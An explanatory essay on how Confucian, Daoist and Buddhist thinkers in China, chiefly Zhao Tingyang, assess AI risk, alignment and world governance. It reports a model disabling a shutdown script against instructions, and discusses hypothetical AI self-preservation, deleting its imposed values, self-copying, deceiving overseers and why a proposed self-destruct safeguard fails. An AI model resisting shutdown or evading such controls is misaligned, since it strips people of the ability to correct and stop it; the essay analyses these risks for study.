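# Non-Western philosophy in the debate on AI safety and governance, and how Western-language discourse represents it

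## What is the debate, and which traditions does it involve?

Philosophers in Confucian, Daoist, Buddhist, African and Indigenous traditions have written about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and about how people should live with it. The Chinese debate is especially extensive and takes place mostly in Chinese. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Bing Song wrote that people around the world often discuss China's ambition to lead in AI, but that "few if any" of Chinese philosophers' discussions of AI's threats and ethics had reached Western-language media.

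Song directs the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank that also publishes Noema. Her centre had organised some of the discussions she was writing about, so she knew the material well but also had a stake in finding it an audience. She gave no count of articles to support "few if any", and there were exceptions. *ChinAI Newsletter 14*, an issue of an English newsletter about AI in China, summarised an essay on superintelligence by the Beijing philosopher Zhao Tingyang and mocked "this fiction that there are no discussions of AI ethics happening in China". One newsletter does little to refute Song's claim. But limited coverage abroad does not show that there is little debate in China, and Di Toro, writing in the Italian journal mediAzioni, calls the Chinese debate on the risks of AI intense, as it is in the West.

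Song also argued that the old traditions help explain why China has panicked less about AI than the West has. This is a separate claim and is easier to dispute. Judging either claim requires some vocabulary from two fields that rarely overlap.

### The vocabulary of AI risk

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes harm from both misuse and malfunctions. The most extreme case is what the report calls a loss of control scenario, in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

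*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out the field's research agenda. It divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. The contributors include people from Shanghai AI Lab, Alibaba and Huawei as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Song's complaint was about philosophers; technical researchers in China and the West already share a working language.

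AI governance covers the laws, standards, agreements and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, written by a group of mostly Chinese researchers for the World Internet Conference, assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of the most capable systems. Most countries had institutions for this, but they did worse at testing systems and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

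In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would either annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. This wording does not mention humans, and a civilisation of machines could arguably count as such life. Writers on AI usually mean human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. The World Internet Conference report lists the main routes to such an outcome as loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities, and adds that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood.

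Much of the worry is about superintelligence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the forerunner of the 2026 document, defines it as AI that can do any cognitive work far better than humans can. Some Chinese authors add self-awareness to the definition, which is a large addition because a system could in principle outperform people at everything without being aware.

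Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whose values these are. Depending on context, they may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, concludes that researchers have produced a large technical literature but have not sufficiently examined what human values are and whose values should count. Philosophers have argued about what human values are for some 2,500 years, in China as well as Greece.

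### Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism

Confucianism goes back to Confucius, who taught in the sixth and fifth centuries BCE, and to successors such as Mencius. Its central virtue is *ren*, usually translated as humaneness or benevolence, and people learn it first at home. *Rethinking personhood and agency*, an article on how AI challenges human-centred concepts, describes the Confucian person as a node in a network of relationships, someone who becomes fully human by filling roles such as child, parent, ruler or friend with propriety and care. Philosophers call this view relational personhood. It differs from views that start with an independent individual who then decides whether to enter into relationships.

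In Confucian thought, care comes in degrees. Mencius held that one should be affectionate to one's parents, humane to people in general and sparing with things, an ordering that scholars call graded love. Later Confucians extended care much further. Zhang Zai, in the eleventh century, called heaven his father and earth his mother, all people his brothers and sisters, and all things his companions. Wang Yangming, around 1500, extended fellow feeling to plants and even stones. Confucian thought therefore offers at least a framework for asking where a robot belongs in the order of care.

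Daoism takes its name from the *Dao*, or Way, the source and natural course of everything. In the book that bears the name of Laozi, the tradition's legendary founder, humans model themselves on earth, earth on heaven, heaven on the Dao, and the Dao on what it already is. Zhuangzi, in the fourth century BCE, wrote that heaven, earth and he himself came into being together. The practical advice that follows is to stop forcing things. *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises* stresses that Daoist texts assume the world has patterns people can go along with, but treat those patterns as complex and mysterious, so being wise doesn't guarantee that someone can work out the rules of the universe and apply them. For the same reason, the article's author doubts that anyone could put ethics into code. Daoism is also a religion, with temples, rituals and many immortals, and the religion and the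 philosophy can lead to different views of a superhuman machine.

Buddhism came to China from India during the Han dynasty (202 BCE to 220 CE). Buddhists teach that everything people perceive is impermanent and that clinging to it causes suffering. They also teach compassion for all sentient beings, meaning all beings that can feel, not only humans. In the Mahayana form that became established in China, every sentient being has Buddha-nature, the capacity for awakening.

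Confucians and Daoists share an older picture of the universe, which Song traces to the *I Ching*, or Book of Changes. In this picture, the universe consists of heaven, earth and humans. Heaven is the larger cosmic order, and earth is the ground and what grows on it. Humans stand between the two. They can learn from nature and help it flourish, and they do well only while they respect its laws. Song reads all three traditions as non-anthropocentric, which means that none of them sets humans above the rest of nature or apart from it.

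*Beyond the algorithm*, an article on trustworthy AI, calls *xin*, the Confucian virtue of trustworthiness, "deeply anthropocentric" because it concerns what a human being says and whether that person judges rightly when to keep their word. A thinker may still deny that humans rule the cosmos while writing almost entirely about how humans should treat each other, and a good deal of Confucian ethics looks like that.

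Song, drawing on the twentieth-century philosopher Thomé Fang, says the three traditions also share a commitment to self-cultivation, the lifelong work of examining and improving oneself. On this account, all three hold that social good begins with personal conduct, so many Chinese philosophers respond to AI by asking what is wrong with the people building it.

### The Berggruen project

The investor Nicolas Berggruen and the journalist Nathan Gardels founded the Berggruen Institute in 2010. In late 2017 its China Center began bringing Chinese philosophers and AI scientists into the same room, and over the next eighteen months or so it ran a series of dialogues and workshops. The organisers put four questions to the participants:

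1. What makes humans, nature and machines what they are, and how are frontier technologies changing it?
2. What ethical framework, if any, should regulate relations between humans and machines?
3. Which human values, if any, should people build into AI, or should AI learn?
4. Where should research in Chinese philosophy go from here?

Most official statements on AI ethics assume that human values should be built into AI and differ over which ones. The "if any" in the middle two let participants question that assumption, and some of them rejected it.

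The Berggruen Institute's *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers* describes one of the workshops, held one March at Peking University. Sixteen scholars gave talks. The philosophers raised questions about the AI revolution, and the scientists gave technical answers. According to the institute's account, AI could not threaten human existence for the time being, and the scientists considered digital ethics the most urgent task. Participants worried about biased algorithms, cyberattacks and great powers eventually dominating AI. The workshop took place before the project's first book came out, so this judgment about existential danger concerns systems far weaker than those of 2026.

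Citic Press published that book, which is more than 300 pages long, in Chinese in early 2020. The Berggruen Institute's press release, *Intelligence and Wisdom*, lists seventeen contributors. Their positions range from Zhao's warning that unlimited technological progress is a dangerous gamble to Gai Fei's Daoist welcome for superintelligence. One contributor, Zeng Yi, is a scientist who six years later co-led the World Internet Conference's work on frontier AI. Another, Yao Zhongqiu, adapted his title from Zhang Zai's line about all things being his companions, replacing "things" with AI. The press release translates the title as "Artificial Intelligence, Human beings and Things", which loses the allusion.

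In August 2020 the China Center held an online workshop with the University of Cambridge on AI and the Chinese classics. According to the Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives*, the Cambridge researcher Kanta Dihal explained there that scholars studying how people imagine AI had relied mainly on English-language sources. Springer published an English volume, also called *Intelligence and Wisdom*, in September 2021. It is smaller than the Chinese book, with nine essays besides Song's introduction. Eight are by contributors to the Chinese book, and the ninth is by Roger Ames, an American scholar of Confucianism. The English volume omits the other nine Chinese contributors' chapters, including Zeng's and the only one whose title mentions Marxism.

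### Why "Eastern" and "Western" are crude labels

Without the Marxism chapter, the 2021 book presents Chinese philosophy to English readers as the work of Confucians, Daoists and Buddhists. The omission matters because Marxism is the official doctrine of the Chinese state, and every university in China teaches it. Other philosophers in China work in the analytic tradition, the style of close logical argument that dominates English-speaking departments, or in phenomenology, a European school that studies the structure of experience. Philosophers often combine several of these traditions. Zhang Xianglong, who is in both versions of the book, uses phenomenology alongside Asian philosophies of mind. Yuk Hui's book on technology in China answers an essay by the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, as Nathan Gardels explains in *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*.

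The ancient schools also disagree with one another. The workshop report from Peking University lists Mohism and Legalism, both rivals of Confucianism, among the Chinese sources worth consulting on AI. Mohists rejected graded love and argued for impartial care for everyone. Legalists trusted clear laws and punishments over the example of virtuous rulers. Someone who wants AI to weigh every person's interests equally could find support in Mozi, the founder of Mohism, but would face opposition from the Confucian Mencius.

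*AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* (2022), a study of the Chinese academic literature, found that scholarship on AI ethics in China is highly diverse. Most of it is not about applying ancient wisdom to new technology. One group of scholars worried about privacy, equality and responsibility, much as their colleagues abroad do, and wanted AI to comply with existing principles. Another group debated more futuristic forms of AI.

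In *The East Has A Philosophy For The Future*, Nathan Gardels quotes a harsher objection from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who says that Western instrumental reason has "colonized" the Eastern mind, so that the old Asian worldview has been lost in the place it came from. Gardels largely agrees, and points to the Communist Party, with its roots in Marxism, as the main importer of Western-style modernisation. The claim is far too sweeping as a description of everyone in China, and the contributors to the Berggruen book are obvious counterexamples, but it is a sound warning against inferring a country's behaviour from its classics. Song concedes that human-centred thinking is still prevalent in rapidly industrialising China. Big Think also cautions that people who claim a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese philosophy may, knowingly or not, be serving business interests and geopolitical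 ambitions.

"Non-Western" is an even cruder term. It groups Confucian role ethics with ubuntu, a southern African ethic in which one becomes a person through other persons, only because neither comes from Europe. The two may have a lot in common, but someone has to show it. "Western-language" is safer because it refers only to the language of a text, not to its author's ancestry or ideas. *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI* (Seok, 2024) is a good test case because a professor at an American university wrote it in English, about Confucianism and robots, for a journal published in Korea.

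## Why does Zhao Tingyang see self-aware AI as a threat to human existence?

Zhao Tingyang works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and was well known as a political philosopher before he wrote about AI. He holds that AI, however capable, becomes a threat to human existence only when it becomes self-aware. He thinks the only sure protection is never to build a self-aware system.

Zhao developed the argument in a 2018 essay, a 2019 paper and a short 2022 book whose title refers to a myth or an elegy. Zhou explains in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of the book, that the myth is the arrival of a super-AI that upsets humans' position as the ones who think and decide, and the elegy is for the humans. The English edition, Zhao's *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities When AI Speaks Its Mind* (2027), puts six essays under the heading "Before ChatGPT" and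 three under "The ChatGPT Era". This division is useful because machines have since done some of the things Zhao said they could not.

### The nearer worries

Zhao's 2018 essay covers near-term as well as distant dangers. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* lists four near-term ones: unemployment, estrangement between people, AI weapons, and a paradox about self-driving cars, which Zhao distinguishes from the better-known trolley problem.

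Zhao is fairly calm about unemployment itself, because earlier technological revolutions destroyed jobs and then created others, and he expects AI to do the same. He worries more about what happens when machines meet every need, so that people no longer have to work or ask each other for anything. On the Confucian view that relationships make a person, someone whom nobody needs loses part of what makes them a person.

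Zhao also fears the benefits of AI. Bertrand (2026), in *What's left for us after AI?*, quotes his warning that "humanity may die of all the good things AI creates". If AI and gene editing offer much longer lives and much better minds, Zhao expects a small class to keep these for itself, and he thinks the excluded majority might prefer a war that ruins everyone. This danger doesn't require self-aware AI, because the hostility comes from people, who could destroy themselves before a superintelligence existed.

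### From Turing machine to self-aware machine

Zhao's main argument starts by classing existing AI as a Turing machine. This abstract machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules and can run any ordinary computer program. An AI of this kind may beat everyone at Go, but it works within rules that people gave it and has no point of view from which to question them. Better performance doesn't change this, just as sharks have become very good at being sharks over millions of years without starting to reflect on it.

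The threat Zhao sees comes from self-consciousness, which he defines by two abilities. *人工智能的心智及其限度*, Qin's Chinese article on the mind of AI and its limits, quotes the definition from Zhao's 2019 paper. A self-conscious mind can express everything, so that anything can become an object of thought, and it can think about its own thinking. Humans do both in natural language and can, for example, write a grammar of English in English.

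A machine with both abilities could examine the rules it runs on. It could invent a universal language of its own, as rich as a human one, and use it to reinterpret and rebuild all its programs. It could then replace the rules people had given it with rules that served its own interests. No human instruction would bind it, and people's survival would depend on what it wanted. Zhao calls this a problem of "de-existence", in Zhou's translation, meaning that the existence of one kind of being endangers another's. Zhao (2019) therefore concludes, in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, that the danger will come from AI's "self-consciousness rather than its capacity".

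Zhao would object even to a benevolent super-AI. People might live comfortably under it, but they would have created their own ruler and given up the power to decide how to exist. In the biblical story, God remains far stronger than the humans he gives free will, whereas humans who built a self-aware AI would be giving free will to something stronger than themselves.

Zhao judges self-aware AI by a standard he takes from the *Book of Changes*. He reads its idea of *shengsheng*, roughly life that keeps giving rise to life, as the purpose of everything people make. Ploughs, boats and legal codes all helped people go on living. A technology that could end the species defeats that purpose, so he would rule it out even if nobody knew the odds of disaster. His case therefore depends less on forecasts than most arguments about AI risk do. The standard is also very strict. Leaving a technology unbuilt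 can be a risk too, if it might have stopped a plague, and *shengsheng* alone is not enough to compare the two risks.

The computer science is the weakest part of the argument. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads its program from the tape and can rewrite that program as it runs. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 implies that programs can use their own complete description. A machine can therefore inspect and alter its own instructions while remaining a Turing machine, and it doesn't have to be aware of doing so. Zhao presumably means something stronger, a machine that judges its rules and wants different ones, but then what the machine wants matters at least as much as its ability to inspect itself.

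His examples are also out of date. He expected a Turing machine asked for the last digit of pi to calculate forever. A program that prints the digits of pi would never stop, but a present-day chatbot replies that there is no last digit. He also thought AI would answer hard mathematical questions by drawing on thinking that humans had already done, but AI systems have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Zhao could answer that a new proof still follows old rules, and he may be right. But the capacity of machines has grown enormously since he wrote, with no agreed sign of awareness, so it is more urgent to know whether capacity is dangerous by itself.

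### Does the danger wait for self-awareness?

The usual argument for AI risk does not assume that the AI is conscious. As Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne summarise it in *AI Safety*, an AI with superhuman capacities could use them to achieve any kind of goal, and some goals might require destroying humanity, intentionally or by accident. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher to whom Ding's title compares Zhao, illustrates this with a hypothetical, highly competent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up the planet to do it.

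Experiments have found similar behaviour in real systems, on a much smaller scale. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave OpenAI's model o3 maths problems and warned it that a script would shut the computer down partway through. In 7 runs out of 100 the model disabled the script, although it had been told to allow the shutdown. The researchers suggested that training had rewarded the model more for finishing problems than for following instructions. Testers and developers reported more such workarounds in 2026.

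People have seen AI models get round restrictions, which is what Zhao fears from a self-aware machine, but this doesn't show that the models are conscious. *人工意识* (Lin, 2025), an introduction to artificial consciousness by a Peking University computer scientist, says that in surveys the public tends to think chatbots are conscious, while experts tend to think they are not. It also calls consciousness a riddle that philosophers have not solved.

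Zhao could reply that a model that disables a script is a faulty tool, which engineers can patch or shut down, whereas a self-aware machine would resist every repair. But whether engineers can shut a machine down depends on what it can do. If it can copy itself to other computers and deceive the people watching it, the engineers may fail whether or not the machine experiences anything.

Some Chinese philosophers have moved towards this position. *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026) announces a book by Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai. Yang argues that the greatest threat from a superintelligence is its "autonomous logic" rather than malevolence, and that even a system with the right values could wreck civilisation by carrying out human goals without limit.

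Zhao has also broadened his term "ontological event", which Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrow in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* to describe what superintelligence would be. In 2022 he used it for an event that gives human life and thought a new origin. He later applied it to any event powerful enough to transform the structures of civilisation, including the invention of a technology. AI could meet that description without being conscious. Such an event need not be a catastrophe, so Zhao can apply the term to unconscious AI without changing his threshold for mortal danger.

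A threshold is also of little use if nobody can tell when a machine has crossed it. Qin broadly accepts Zhao's definition of self-consciousness but objects that Zhao neither shows how a machine would acquire it nor offers a test for it. Qin proposes one, using an imaginary robot forest ranger called Azhi. Each action open to Azhi has a score for the task and a score for damage to itself. Saving the most trees might score 10 for the task and 10 for damage, because it destroys Azhi's program. A machine that always chooses that action fails the test.

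In one case, Azhi must choose between two actions with the same total score. One earns 5 for the task without damage, and the other earns 8 but damages the hardware by 3. If Azhi learns without being told to prefer the action that leaves it intact, Qin counts it as functionally self-conscious, provided that ordinary people in the same situation choose likewise. An engineer could run this test, but a simple program that gives extra weight to hardware damage would make the same choice, so the test detects self-preservation but does not establish awareness. That may be enough for safety purposes, because self-preservation is what interferes with switching a machine off.

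One can also doubt that self-awareness would make AI hostile. Wang and Ma use evolutionary theory and game theory in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* to argue that humans and conscious AI could live together in harmony. Cooperation in such games usually depends on each side having something to offer or some way to retaliate. Roughly equal parties have both, but Zhao is worried about the unequal case, in which a superintelligence might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them.

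### Why he would not teach AI human values

The usual remedy for a powerful machine with the wrong goals is alignment. The AI scientist Zeng Yi defended it in a People's Daily interview, which China Daily published in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026). He said that if a superintelligence's goals differ even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe. He wants developers to build safety into the system's "genes", in China Daily's translation.

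Zhao thinks the remedy makes things worse. In a line that Bertrand quotes, he says that making AI share human values "may very well be a suicidal mistake". He has three reasons:

1. People hold conflicting values. An AI that adopted one group's would look on everyone else as opponents.
2. Human desires, emotions and values are where hostility comes from. People make enemies because they want things, and they use their values to justify the fight. A machine that learned to be like us would learn this as well.
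3. A self-aware AI would have interests of its own. It would treat an ethical code written for the benefit of humans as a kind of virus and delete it.

If a super-AI must come, Zhao hopes it will have no desires at all. He compares such a mind to Buddha-nature and recalls the Monkey King of the novel *Journey to the West*, who terrorised heaven. Even after the Monkey King was imprisoned under a mountain, the gods did not feel safe until he became a Buddha.

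The hope for a Buddha-like machine is hard to square with the claim that the machine would delete its ethical code, because a mind without preferences has no reason to delete anything or to put its own freedom first. Such a machine is possible only if self-awareness can exist without desire, and in that case self-awareness is not what makes AI dangerous. Zhao therefore has to give up either this hope or the claim that self-awareness is the danger. The most defensible position is that the danger comes from desire.

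Researchers who favour alignment would say that nobody can build a useful AI without wants, because any useful AI pursues some goal, even if the goal is only to finish a list of maths problems. An AI built without human values would still pursue its goal, but with no regard for the people in its way.

They could add that an AI can understand human values without acquiring human vices, just as a good nurse can know what a jealous patient wants without becoming jealous. Alignment requires an AI to understand what people care about and act on it, which doesn't take ambition, tribal loyalty or a wish for revenge. Still, Zhao's warning has some force against current methods. Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, in which people boast, scheme, hold grudges and plead for their lives, and nobody knows how to make the models learn only kindness from it.

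Whether a self-aware AI would delete the values it was given depends largely on whether those values are its own. Bostrom has argued that an intelligent agent will usually protect its final goals, because it judges any proposed change by the goals it already has. A parent who loves their children would refuse a pill that ended that love, even if it would make life easier. If engineers could make concern for people one of an AI's final goals, the AI would have the same reason to keep it. If they only add prohibitions to a system with other goals, Zhao is probably right that it will delete them when it can. Engineers would find it hard to tell from the outside which kind of system they had built.

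Of Zhao's three objections, the conflict between different people's values holds up best. Xu starts from the same difficulty in *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战*, an article on the alignment problem and the Chinese AI model DeepSeek. Xu's partial answer is that an aligned system should preserve the inherited assumptions that reflect cultural diversity and screen out harmful biases. Xu defines a bias as an assumption that someone clings to despite plain counterexamples. This definition works well for prejudices about facts, but it helps less when two people agree on every fact about a dying patient and disagree on whether a doctor may end the patient's life.

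Chinese engineers have not generally followed Zhao. In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) name uncontrollable autonomous consciousness as a source of danger, much as he does. But they recommend giving such systems human values and strictly limiting their basic values.

### Abundant energy and a self-destruct mechanism

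Zhao does not rely on prohibition alone. He also lists minimum conditions for living alongside a super-AI, in case one appears.

The first condition is that humans and AI must not compete for resources, which would require an almost unlimited supply of energy from highly efficient solar power or nuclear fusion. Abundant energy would remove one motive for conflict, but it would not supply land, metals or computer chips, and a growing AI system might use as much energy as anyone could provide. Zhao's own account of human conflict also counts against this condition. He argues that people fight over power and status, which lose their value when everyone has them, so ending material scarcity would not bring peace. Similarly, abundant energy would not satisfy a self-aware AI that wanted control.

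Zhao also wants a mechanism that destroys the AI whenever it tries to change or delete its own programming, including the mechanism itself. He models it on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic, whose axioms a computer could list, contains statements that it can neither prove nor refute. He imagines code that the AI could likewise never resolve from within.

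The analogy fails because Gödel's theorem limits what a system can prove, and a machine can delete a file without proving anything about it. The trigger would also depend on what counts as self-modification. An AI that learns from experience changes itself constantly, so a strict trigger would destroy it almost immediately. A loose trigger would miss an AI that left its own code alone but wrote an improved copy on another computer or persuaded an engineer to make the change. Henry Rice's 1953 theorem also rules out any general procedure for deciding from a program's code how it will behave. Engineers can still build hardware that detects tampering with one particular file, which is useful but falls far short of an undeletable bomb.

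Zhao himself called the device a philosophical fancy. He thought a sufficiently reflective AI might crack it, or a disturbed AI might deliberately set it off after people had come to depend on the system for survival. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, discusses what appears to be the same device under the name "Gödel bomb" and reports that its proposer has abandoned it.

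Yang would replace it with the principle that a superintelligence should treat humans as ends and obey an order to shut down, without arguing its way out of the order or copying itself elsewhere. But this relies on implanting a supreme value in a superintelligence, and Zhao's objection was that such a machine would remove it. In a comment recommending Yang's 2026 book, which the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published, Zhao said that all response strategies "have their shortcomings and may prove ineffective".

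### A world order strong enough to say no

That leaves prohibition, which somebody has to enforce. Zhao doubts that companies and states will restrain themselves, for a reason familiar from game theory. Each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all stopped. He thinks moral appeals have little effect once money, technology and political power are on the same side. He therefore turns to tianxia, "all under heaven", the theory of world order for which he was already known.

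His version has three principles. The whole world becomes a single political unit, so that no country is an outsider onto which others can shift their burdens. Members put reducing harm to each other ahead of increasing their own gains. Finally, a change counts as an improvement only if everybody benefits. Economists normally use Vilfredo Pareto's weaker standard, which requires only that someone gain and nobody lose. An AI that made its owners richer and left everyone else as they were would meet Pareto's standard but not Zhao's. According to Zhou, Zhao believes that only such a system could manage the world's technological risks.

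Bostrom (2018) reaches a similar conclusion without Confucian premises. In *弱势世界假设*, the Chinese version of his paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. One day someone may draw a black ball, a technology that destroys civilisation by default. He concludes that a stable world would need much stronger preventive policing and global governance. Both thinkers would need an authority that the most powerful governments could not ignore, although Zhao worries more about restraining capital and dominant states, while Bostrom worries more about stopping anyone anywhere from using the black ball.

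Many critics suspect that tianxia is another name for a Chinese empire. The political scientist William Callahan argued in 2008 that it would replace the present hegemony with a new one, a modernised form of imperial China's hierarchy. The historian Ge Zhaoguang objected that the old texts placed the Chinese at the centre of tianxia and ranked them above the "barbarians" around them. Official Chinese talk of a shared future for humanity probably adds to the suspicion, whatever Zhao intends by his theory.

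Zhao answers that he is proposing a concept and has no wish to restore an empire. His model is the Zhou dynasty, which came to power around 1046 BCE, more than eight centuries before China had an emperor. The Zhou were a small people who had to lead many larger ones, so they needed an order that others would find worth joining. Zhao says a future tianxia would also be voluntary, would let cultures keep their own ways of life, and would belong to the whole world, not to China.

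This is a reasonable reply about intentions, and nothing in his three principles puts China at the top. The history supports him less, since the Zhou took power by conquest, put down a major rebellion soon afterwards and installed royal relatives as lords over much of the territory. The principles also don't settle who would run the new system. Some body would have to inspect data centres, decide which research was too dangerous and overrule the United States or China when either refused to stop. It would be the most powerful institution on earth, and Zhao has warned that a small class could seize control of advanced technology and never give it up. He also thinks that no existing method of public choice, including democracy, produces decisions that are rational for everyone. He should give a more definite answer about how members could remove bad rulers, because they could not leave a world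 with no outside.

Another difficulty is that a political order that includes every country would take decades to build, if anyone could build it at all, and developers are working towards superintelligence now. But Zhao's reasoning about AI races does not require the whole of tianxia. Most countries have joined treaties that ban chemical weapons and restrict nuclear ones, and they did so without a world government. Countries sometimes break those treaties, and inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant more easily than they could detect self-awareness in a computer. Inspectors would have nothing to check under a treaty based on Zhao's threshold, but they could at least look for violations of limits on computing power, self-copying or access to weapons.

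## How do Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thinkers in China judge AI?

Zhao Tingyang would never build a self-aware machine, because he thinks humans would no longer be the ones who decide. Chenyang Li, a Confucian philosopher in Singapore who contributed to the same Berggruen book, doubts that humans had a special place to begin with, and he spends much of his essay on how to live with such machines. Knowing a contributor's school doesn't help much in guessing their view, because the Confucians disagree with each other about robots, and so do the Daoists. Some contributors also work outside China, including Stephen Angle and Robin Wang, who teach in the United States.

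### Where AI belongs in the order of care

Li describes a series of discoveries that lowered humans' view of themselves. Copernicus moved the earth out of the centre of the universe, Darwin gave humans animal ancestors, and Freud argued that reason governs only a small part of the mind. In Li's account, people could still take pride in their intelligence, but machines now have that too. Li is equally critical of his own tradition's claims about what makes humans unique. Mencius thought humans differed from animals because they cannot bear to see suffering, but engineers can program a machine to stop when it "perceives" suffering. Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, thought that only humans form communities, but combat robots can coordinate too. When Li announces the end of humanity, he means the end of humans' claim to be special, not their extinction.

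His answer to Mencius depends on the quotation marks around "perceives". Mencius imagined someone who sees a child about to fall into a well and immediately feels alarm, without thinking of the parents' gratitude or the neighbours' praise. A car with automatic brakes may stop for the same child, but nobody supposes that it feels alarm.

Li's practical proposal survives this objection. He starts from Mencius's three grades of love, which are, in descending order, for parents, for people in general and for things, and he places AI among the things. Mencius's verb for loving things, *ai*, suggests both valuing them and not wasting them. Someone can therefore own an AI, use it every day and still owe it careful handling.

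But some AI systems, unlike ploughs or dogs, make decisions with moral content. Li thinks these systems are candidates for the middle grade, the humaneness that people owe each other. He would promote each one separately, and some further than others. He considers this an advantage over Kant's ethics, in which a being is either rational, with full moral standing, or outside morality. Confucians already assume that people reach different levels of moral refinement, so they can treat an AI as a moral being without treating it as an equal.

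Li raises a machine to the middle grade because of its ability, but Mencius ranks by relationship. A newborn baby makes no ethical decisions and still belongs among people, while a brilliant stranger ranks no closer than any other stranger. If ability did not put the baby in the middle grade, Li needs to explain why it should put a machine there. Li also says that the primary purpose of advanced AI must be to benefit humanity. People have often said similar things about servants, but they don't usually say them about someone they are treating humanely.

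Sympathy is also an unreliable guide. Li mentions a US Army officer who called off a test of a mine-clearing robot as inhumane because the robot kept crawling as it lost its legs one by one. Li takes this as a sign that intelligence draws people towards machines, but the robot could have got this reaction without being intelligent, just by looking as if it was suffering.

Other Confucians disagree about whether the promotion is possible. JeeLoo Liu (2023), a philosopher in California, argues that robots with built-in Confucian moral codes could qualify as artificial moral agents on the basis of their behaviour, whether or not they think as humans do. *Ethical Reflection on Human-Machine Relationship in the Age of Intelligence* (2024), an article in a Beijing journal, holds that ethical relations and laws belong only to humans, and would even if a super-AI existed. In its view, robots may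 "participate" in ethical life through their programs, but this doesn't make them ethical subjects. This position reserves ethical status for humans mostly by definition, and a defender of Li could ask what observation would count against it.

The Chinese language may influence the argument. Loi (2026), in *Are AI Robots Human?*, points out that *jiqiren*, the Chinese word for a robot, combines "machine" with "human", and thinks this leads Confucian writers to picture robots in human terms. Li suggests that the word fits a person with AI connected to their brain better than it fits a device. English has the opposite bias, since "robot" comes from a Czech word for forced labour.

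Gan Chunsong, a Confucian philosopher at Peking University, worries more about what machines will do to families than about the standing of machines. He fears that biotechnology will separate having children from sex and birth, and so weaken the kinship on which Confucian ethics is based. He is also horrified by the idea of a self-aware robot that can manage emotions. He says nobody can predict what goals such a robot would set itself, or how it would use its physical and mental superiority to protect those goals.

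If people cannot resist building conscious machines, however, Gan wants the machines to have emotions, above all family affection. This is probably a second-best proposal, since a powerful mind that cares about its family may be safer than one that cares about nobody. It may not be much safer, though, because family affection is partial. Confucius approved of a son who covers up for a father who has stolen a sheep, and a machine with that sort of loyalty might conceal what its owner or another machine had done. In *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, Di Toro (2026) notes that contemporary thinkers tend to leave filial piety, the love and respect children owe their parents, out of the values they propose for AI, because it is so closely tied to human families.

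### A robot for an ageing parent

Suppose an 82-year-old widow lives alone and her son works in another city. He buys her a robot that lifts her out of bed, brings her pills and talks to her in the evenings.

On Li's reasoning, the son can easily justify buying the robot. It is a thing, and he should use it well and not abuse it. Li wants care robots to have an overriding rule against hurting anyone, which he compares to the doctor's principle of first doing no harm. Then one evening the mother refuses her heart pills and asks the robot not to tell her son. The robot has to weigh her wishes against her health, and the rule does not settle what it should do, because both telling him and keeping quiet could hurt her.

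If the robot handles such decisions well, Li has a reason to move it up from things towards people. The son might then owe the robot itself some consideration, and perhaps should not order it to lie to his mother. In a fire he should still save his mother first, then the neighbour, then the robot. He also still owes his mother affection, the most demanding of the three grades, and nothing in Li's scheme lets him hand that over to a machine.

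In a 2019 essay that Di Toro discusses, Gan argues that people become fully human by learning from other people, and that joy and frustration are part of the process. He is writing about education, but the argument also applies to care, where he would probably consider the son first. A son who never has to get up in the night for his mother misses some of the frustration and the practice that comes with it, and his own children don't see him caring for her. The family may get better nursing but lose one of the ways its members learn to be good.

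Gan also fears what the robot might do if it became self-aware and decided that the son's visits upset his mother. It is stronger than she is, controls her medicine, and has her trust. Family affection might make it gentle with her, but it might also make it a rival to the son.

Confucius would have recognised part of the problem. He complained that people called it filial piety merely to feed their parents, when they also fed their dogs and horses, and he asked what the difference was without respect. A robot can feed parents far better than a busy son can, but its help doesn't make the son more respectful.

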